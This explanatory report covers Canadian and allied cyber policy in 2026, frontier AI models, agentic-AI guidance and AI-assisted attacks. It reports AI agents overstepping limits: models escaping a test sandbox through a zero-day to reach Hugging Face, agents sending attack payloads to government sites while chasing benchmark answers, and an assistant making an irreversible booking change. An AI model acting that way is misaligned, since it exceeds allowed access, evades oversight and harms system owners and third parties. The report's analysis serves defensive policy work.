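Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. Under a program called Project Glasswing, it first gave the model to about 50 organizations so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, reported more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws found so far and announced about 150 new members. It also described verifying, disclosing and patching the flaws as the new bottleneck. This suggests the Cyber Centre was right that vendors would issue patches more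 often, though customers are protected only after the vendor fixes a flaw and they install the fix.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, confirmed the same day that the government had joined and had access to Mythos through the Cyber Centre, according to Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026). He would not say which companies had access. In a statement quoted in BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model*, he said the access would help Canada's defenders understand vulnerabilities and test systems. BetaKit noted that Canada now relied on the will of an American company.

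On 12 June the White House ordered a ban on foreign nationals using two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic disabled them for everyone, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported. Some early Glasswing members kept access to Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, but it is unclear whether the Cyber Centre was among them. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reported that the US government had lifted the restrictions by 30 June.

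### The June statements

During the suspension, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies, including Rajiv Gupta of the Cyber Centre, issued a joint statement to business leaders. They predicted that frontier models would exceed industry expectations and transform both attack and defence, and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

They asked leaders to take five actions:

1. Reduce the number of systems that outsiders can reach.
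2. Install patches faster.
3. Deal with old systems that vendors no longer support.
4. Tighten control over who can access critical systems.
5. Prepare for incidents, on the assumption that some attacks will succeed.

The agency heads admitted that none of this was new. They wanted boards and executives to treat it as urgent and to give their security staff the authority and money to act. Their warning of change within months is hard to test because they did not define the change or say how likely it was. The warning was probably more useful for getting executives' attention than as a forecast.

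The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) added its own, more specific statement on 24 June. It said that defenders who used to have days or weeks to react now sometimes had only hours. It repeated most of the five actions and added others, such as collecting logs in one place, checking that outside service providers are secure and reporting incidents quickly. It mentioned its participation in Project Glasswing but not the American order. Gupta called strong cyber hygiene, meaning routine measures such as patching and access control, an organization's "most powerful and effective advantage".

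### AI agents

Both June statements encouraged organizations to use AI in their own defence. Less than two months earlier, the same agencies had urged caution about agentic AI, which can act without waiting for a person. The main document is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published in May and co-authored by the Cyber Centre and American, British and New Zealand agencies.

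The agencies define an agentic system as one or more agents that rely on an AI model to interpret the state of the world, make decisions and take actions. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, it can pursue a loosely stated goal, make long-term plans and use other software. Some systems can also create more agents to handle parts of a task. The agencies sort the risks into five categories.

| Risk | How it arises | Example from the guidance |
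|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs | An attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments |
| Design and configuration | The system has weak checks or unsafe components | A customer support agent keeps relying on permissions it checked only at start-up |
| Behaviour | An agent acts in a way nobody intended, or someone manipulates it | An agent told to keep a system running turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
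| Structural | Agents and tools depend on one another | One agent invents a fact and the others act on it |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace the cause of an action | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and their logs do not show which one caused it |

In one of the agencies' examples, an organization lets an agent that installs patches write to files almost anywhere on company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, deleting records that investigators might need. The insider is not in the privileged IT group, but the agent's permissions allow the deletion no matter who asks.

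The agent did exactly what someone told it to do, though the agencies classify this case under behaviour. The mistake was to give it so much access. The agencies' remedies address that mistake by limiting an agent to the access its task requires, keeping it from writing to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

The agencies' general rule is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They advise organizations to start small and increase an agent's access and independence in stages, with people monitoring each change and able to reverse it. They also suggest considering whether a tedious process could be dropped instead of automated. The general rule is stricter than the rest of the document, which includes advice on approving high-stakes actions and notes that agents are already used in critical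 infrastructure and defence. The rule makes most sense for the early stages.

Two incidents that summer supported the caution. In a notice of 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a test in which OpenAI had asked its models to solve a hacking benchmark with some safeguards turned off. The models broke out of the test environment, partly through a zero-day vulnerability, and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the solution. Technology Decisions' *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reported a much smaller incident, in which an AI assistant in Australia booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, a change it could not undo.

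### Using AI for defence

In its notice discussing the OpenAI test, the Australian Signals Directorate said agents could still become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders if organizations began with lower-risk uses. Elsewhere, it argued that defenders would have the advantage only if they adopted AI tools at least as quickly as attackers did and had the capacity to check and fix what the tools found. It is hard to move that quickly while extending an agent's powers in careful stages.

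The agencies' fullest attempt to reconcile the two is a guide to AI in cyber defence. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued it alone on 27 May. The Cyber Centre joined later with the British and New Zealand agencies, as it announced in *Joint guidance on opportunities for artificial intelligence in cyber defence*. NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026) dates the joint version to 12 August. No American agency co-authored it.

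Much of the tension disappears because in many of the recommended uses, the AI only advises. It can review new code for flaws, sort thousands of alerts or draft an incident report, and a person decides what to do next. For tools that act, the Australian text allows autonomous actions only if they are narrow, preapproved and reversible. A person has to approve any action that is high-impact or "state-changing". Taken literally, "state-changing" covers almost everything a defensive tool might do, including quarantining a file. The sensible reading is that people can approve small, easily reversed steps in advance. That reading would allow CSE's own malware classifier, which quarantines files automatically.

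This works well for small steps but less well for large, urgent ones. Suppose ransomware starts spreading through a hospital at three in the morning. An AI tool could disconnect an infected laptop immediately, because staff can reconnect it later. Disconnecting the patient records server is also reversible, but it would disrupt the whole hospital, so the tool has to wait for a person to approve it. If that takes an hour, the ransomware may already have locked the records. The hospital could approve the step in advance, but an attacker could then fake an infection to make the tool shut the records down. The agencies are probably right to require a person's approval here, but this means someone has to be on call all night, which many small organizations cannot afford.

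The guide is weaker on access to information. To find ways an attacker might get in, a defensive tool needs information about how the network is connected, who can access what, and where the flaws are. In one of the Australian text's examples, a security team gives an AI model "relatively broad permissions" to do this, and the model finds dangerous combinations of minor weaknesses. This work is useful, but it is neither low-risk nor non-sensitive, because an attacker who compromised the model would learn the organization's weaknesses even if the model could not change anything. Using an agent for it would therefore break the rule the agencies had set in May.

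## AI-assisted attacks on Canadian systems, May to December 2026

In May 2026, the Cyber Centre and its allies advised organizations to keep AI agents to low-risk tasks. That same month, what appear to have been AI agents tried to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada, the federal institution that keeps the country's historical records. There is no sign that anyone told them to. By the autumn, the Cyber Centre was warning about people who deliberately attack organizations with AI tools. On 30 November, the government disclosed a breach of an export permit system at Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, and said it suspected AI-enabled tools had been used. These cases differ in who was responsible and in how strong the evidence of AI use is.

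### Agents looking for old divorce records

Transluce, a San Francisco research lab that monitors AI activity, described the library case on 30 September. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports 899 requests to the institution's collection search on 28 May and 9 June, related to Canadian divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Most were ordinary queries, but 13 contained attack payloads, text meant to expose weaknesses in the search software. These attempts were basic and apparently failed. Transluce found no case in its data of agents reaching non-public information.

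The requests went through Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that fetches and saves pages when users ask, so an agent can use it to read a website indirectly. The archive also keeps a trace of each request, so outsiders could reconstruct what happened without the Canadian government's logs, but they could not see the agents' instructions or reasoning.

Transluce said the requests resembled other activity from around the same time, which it had attributed to OpenAI. It said both used Arquivo.pt, searched aggressively for obscure information and probed for security flaws, but it did not confidently attribute these requests to OpenAI.

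The evidence was stronger in an American case. On 17 June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website and tried and failed to get around its normal filters. The data they wanted matched a question in DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark that tests how well AI systems find obscure facts online. The question is which of four southern states had the most school counsellors per student reported as a victim of race-related harassment or bullying. More than 10,000 of the requests had a tag beginning with "oai", presumably short for OpenAI, and nearly all of those used the combination of settings needed to answer the question.

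Cable and colleagues inferred that nobody had given those agents a hacking task, and that the agents were being graded on whether they found the answer and tried whatever might work. The same explanation would fit the Canadian requests. A person who could not find a 1907 divorce in the catalogue would probably have written to an archivist. The allied agencies had warned of this kind of behaviour in May, giving the example of an agent that turns off security updates to keep a system running. Any company that rewarded its agents for finding obscure facts might teach them the same habits, so Transluce was right to be cautious about naming OpenAI.

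Transluce notified the Canadian government on Monday 28 September, and the Cyber Centre responded the next day, according to The Canadian Press' *AI agent attempted to hack Library and Archives Canada* (2026). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Statement regarding reported activity targeting Government of Canada websites* (2026) said there was "no indication that government systems have been compromised at this time" and that public websites routinely receive automated and potentially malicious requests.

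This answer is credible, since Transluce had found no breach either, but the Cyber Centre gave it after one day, while it was still assessing the reports. It also did not say whether anyone in government had noticed the requests in the nearly four months before Transluce got in touch. Thirteen bad queries are easy to miss in a national archive's traffic, though they would matter more on a system that held private files.

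### Attacks on industrial controllers

In September, the Cyber Centre warned that attackers were using AI to find and attack industrial control systems exposed to the internet. In a later summary, it reported that the campaign affected critical manufacturing, energy, water and wastewater, chemical plants, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities. The summary does not specify whether any of the affected sites were in Canada.

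American agencies had issued a similar warning on 19 August. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reported that unidentified attackers were targeting Siemens controllers, small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps. The attackers searched the internet for exposed controllers and used AI-generated scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. The agencies described reconnaissance and preparation, but called it an "active threat". It is unclear whether the two governments were describing the same campaign.

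In April, the Cyber Centre had relayed a British finding that AI was much weaker at attacking industrial control systems than office networks. The later warnings are consistent with this. An attacker who already knows of a flaw in a controller may need AI only to write a script and work through a list of exposed machines, which is much easier than having a model take over a plant by itself. The extra time that plant operators seemed to have in April therefore applied mostly to those whose controllers were not connected to the internet.

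### Storm-0940 and ARTEX

The best-documented case of attackers using AI involves Storm-0940, Microsoft's name for a Chinese hacking group. In late October, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026) relayed Microsoft's finding that the group had used an AI framework called ARTEX against hundreds of organizations. In some cases, the group took less than three hours to go from choosing a target to gaining administrator access to its cloud systems, which typically allows someone to create accounts and open other people's files.

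ARTEX is a tool for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. Like many such tools, it works just as well for someone without permission. It helped Storm-0940 identify targets, test passwords and explore the systems it got into. The Cyber Centre stressed that none of these techniques are new. ARTEX added the ability to link them and repeat them across many targets without a person carrying out each step.

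The "hundreds" are organizations that Storm-0940 used the tool against, and the Cyber Centre did not say how many the group broke into. The three-hour figure describes only some cases, probably the fastest. Even so, a security team that reviews its sign-in logs every morning could learn of an attack long after the intruder had become an administrator.

The Cyber Centre judged that cyber attacks "are not yet fully autonomous". People still choose the targets, set the objectives and oversee the operation, while machines do more of the remaining work. This fits Storm-0940, but not the Library and Archives Canada incident, where somebody presumably set a research task and the agents apparently turned to hacking on their own. Those attempts were crude and failed, so the judgement holds for serious attacks but is less useful as a description of all hacking attempts on government websites.

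Most of the bulletin's recommendations are familiar, and the Cyber Centre said that AI makes established practices more important. The recommendations also match how the Storm-0940 attacks worked.

| What the attacker does | Recommended measures that get in the way |
|---|---|
| Searches for targets | Remove internet-facing services that nobody needs and patch the rest promptly |
| Tests passwords | Require phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication for administrators, remote access and other important accounts |
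| Explores a compromised system | Limit what each user and application can reach, and separate important systems |
| Seeks greater access | Watch for unusual sign-ins, new credentials and unexpected changes in access |
| Finishes within hours | Decide in advance who can isolate an account or network, and rehearse incidents that unfold in hours |

The last row is probably the most valuable for organizations that already have decent security. Software may flag an intruder in minutes, but finding an executive who can authorize shutting down a network could take the person on duty most of the three hours.

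The Cyber Centre said much of this activity was still widespread and "noisy" enough for sophisticated defenders to detect. It thought AI-enabled attacks would "likely" become more targeted and harder to see. "Likely" expresses modest confidence on the Centre's scale, but the forecast seems almost safe, because attackers who get caught have a reason to be quieter and the technology was improving quickly.

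### What the tool shares count

iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reported that a second group linked to China had used ARTEX, and that it had also appeared in financially motivated campaigns. Its developer stopped publishing the source code on 8 October, but by then people had copied the project more than 12,000 times, and nobody can recall those copies. Many of them may belong to researchers or curious programmers.

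In its advisory of 21 November, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security estimated that ARTEX accounted for about 46% of the infrastructure it had observed worldwide for AI-enabled attack tools, CyberStrikeAI for 28% and PentAGI for 14%. Several other tools made up the remaining 12% or so.

These percentages measure infrastructure, essentially the servers associated with each tool, rather than attacks or victims. If analysts found 100 servers and 46 ran ARTEX, one of the 46 might belong to spies attacking hundreds of organizations, ten to security companies testing their clients' networks, and several to people who installed the tool and never used it. ARTEX's share would be 46% whether it was used in nearly all the break-ins or hardly any.

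The Cyber Centre also gave no total, so the 46% could represent dozens of servers or thousands. It could count only what it could find, so a tool that leaves a recognizable trace on the internet will look more common than one that is harder to detect. The most worrying attackers are likely to be good at avoiding detection. The figures are a reasonable guide to which tools defenders should learn to recognize first, but they have little use beyond that.

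According to the same advisory, activity from servers running ARTEX had targeted Canadian organizations in multiple sectors for several months and was continuing. The Cyber Centre had not attributed the activity to anyone. It said that organizations that are targeted have not necessarily been breached, and that it notifies organizations when it learns they are being targeted.

So many people have ARTEX that Storm-0940's use of it is not evidence that China was behind the Canadian activity. The Cyber Centre considers China "almost certainly" the greatest ongoing cyber espionage threat to Canada, but it described the earlier Chinese operations behind that concern as distinct from the AI tool activity in the advisory.

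Some of the advisory's strongest language is about what AI could do. Citing its ransomware playbook, the Cyber Centre wrote that agentic AI can find weak points, get past defences, install malware and erase the evidence in a single stream of activity, and that steps that once took days or weeks can now take minutes. The case it described in October took up to three hours and had people overseeing it. That speed is already enough to defeat many organizations, and the case is a better basis for planning than a general claim about minutes.

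### The breach at Global Affairs Canada

Four days after the date on the advisory, Global Affairs Canada learned that someone had breached New Export Controls Online (NEXCOL), the web system companies use to apply for permits to export controlled goods and technology. The main official accounts are Global Affairs Canada's *Statement by Minister of Foreign Affairs on cyber security breach* (2026) and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Statement from the Office of the Chief Information Officer* (2026), both dated 30 November. Caruso-Moro and Niari's *More than 125,000 files compromised in Global Affairs cyberattack* (2026) reports the numbers that Foreign Minister Anita Anand released the next day.

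| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 November | Global Affairs Canada learns of the breach, after the government detects unauthorized activity on its networks |
| 28 November | The department finishes restoring NEXCOL, which it had taken offline to add protections and test them |
| 30 November | The government discloses the wider activity and the breach; Anand directs officials to contact affected users |
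| 1 December | Anand says the breach affected about 4,600 people and organizations and 125,000 documents, and that the department has contacted everyone affected |
| 2 December | Defence Minister David McGuinty says the attack is under control, but has no new details on the culprit or the scale of the damage |

The numbers may change, as the department gave them "at this point", according to IANS's *Canada says 125,000 govt files affected in cyber breach* (2026). The department found out about the breach on 25 November. IANS gave that as the date the breach occurred, but the government has not said when the intruders got in or how long they had access.

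It also has not described the documents. Export permit applications normally identify the goods, the buyer and the intended use, and the goods can include weapons and sensitive technology. A foreign intelligence service would want to know who is buying these goods from Canada, and a criminal could use the same files to extort the exporters, so the contents do little to identify the culprit.

There is little public evidence that AI was involved. The Treasury Board Secretariat, which oversees the administration of federal departments, said it had detected unauthorized activity over several weeks that "appears to be the result" of attackers using AI-enabled tools. Anand repeated this description of the wider activity and said officials had uncovered the NEXCOL breach after detecting that activity. This suggests the breach was part of it, but neither statement explains why investigators suspected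 AI. They might have noticed unusual speed or many parallel attempts, or seen a server they already knew. Speed alone would be weak evidence, because hackers automated their work long before they had language models.

Officials have not named a tool either, and by 2 December none had publicly connected the breach to ARTEX or Storm-0940. The Treasury Board Secretariat cited the Cyber Centre's November advisory, in which ARTEX features heavily, but only for the general point that more attackers are using automated and AI-enabled tools. Servers running ARTEX had been targeting Canadian organizations for months, so a connection is possible, but the attacker may have used something else.

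The Secretariat added that other organizations in Canada and abroad had detected similar incidents, and that many of the techniques and vulnerabilities behind AI-enabled attacks are well known. Faster patching might have stopped the intruders if they used a known flaw in NEXCOL, but not if they used a new flaw or a stolen password.

### Patches and outages

The government immediately responded as the Cyber Centre had advised in the spring, by installing patches quickly and accepting more outages. It took some public web pages and services offline while staff blocked the activity and applied patches, and warned that it might do so again. Prime Minister Mark Carney defended the interruptions, saying that "the speed with which you have to act is much faster" than in the past. NEXCOL was back within three days of the discovery. Most exporters could probably tolerate that delay, but a similar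 outage in a benefits or border system would do more harm.

The Treasury Board Secretariat also linked its statement to a *Direction on Government of Canada Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Era*, a notice for implementing federal security policy. Departments must follow Treasury Board policy, so the direction should have more force than the Cyber Centre's frontier AI advice to organizations in general.

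Some of the government's reassurance was less impressive. On 29 September, after the library attempts, the Cyber Centre said that its "world-class cyber defence tools" were designed to detect and block malicious activity, regardless of its source. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat repeated the sentence on 30 November, after intruders had reached 125,000 documents. The tools may well have limited the damage and detected the wider activity, but they evidently did not block all of it.

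Scott Jones, the chief of CSE, told a cyber security conference on 2 December that "we are not doomed", CP24 reported. He said people should expect attacks to disrupt the digital services they rely on, and compared these disruptions to an accident that causes a traffic jam. He also argued that AI helps defenders, and that "software today is more secure than it was yesterday".

The comparison works for outages, which end, but less well for stolen documents, because the department cannot make them confidential again. Jones's claim about software is plausible, given what Project Glasswing had found, but attackers can use AI to look for organizations that have not installed the fixes.

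### Voluntary advice and international rules

Outside the federal government, almost all of the Cyber Centre's advice that autumn was voluntary. People who want binding rules can point out that the October bulletin repeated much of the agency's advice from April and June. A company that had ignored the earlier advice could ignore the bulletin too, and could do nothing even after the Cyber Centre notified it that someone was targeting its systems.

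The government's limited response so far has been to say that basic security practices still work and to pursue rules at home and abroad. Bill C-8 applies to designated operators in sectors such as banking and energy, but not to most businesses and towns. Carney wants countries to coordinate AI safety measures and has proposed a "technology stability" board to regulate AI. CP24 reported that he called the next six months "essential" and planned to work through the G7, the G20 and ad hoc coalitions. Anand said she would raise collective responses to cyber threats with NATO foreign ministers.

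Attackers breached Global Affairs even though it is a federal department that already had to follow government security policy and had the Cyber Centre defending its network. The breach complicates the case for binding rules because mandatory standards did not keep the department safe, but it is a poor argument for making standards optional for other organizations. If attackers can get into a department with that much help, they will have an easier time with a small utility that has neither the staff nor any obligation to improve its security.

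International rules could require AI developers to test their agents more carefully before giving them internet access, which might have prevented the attempts on Library and Archives Canada. The rules would do less about ARTEX, because thousands of people already have it. A regulator might still make such tools harder to run on commercial AI models by requiring providers to detect and cut off attackers. Attackers could then switch to models on their own computers, which no provider monitors.
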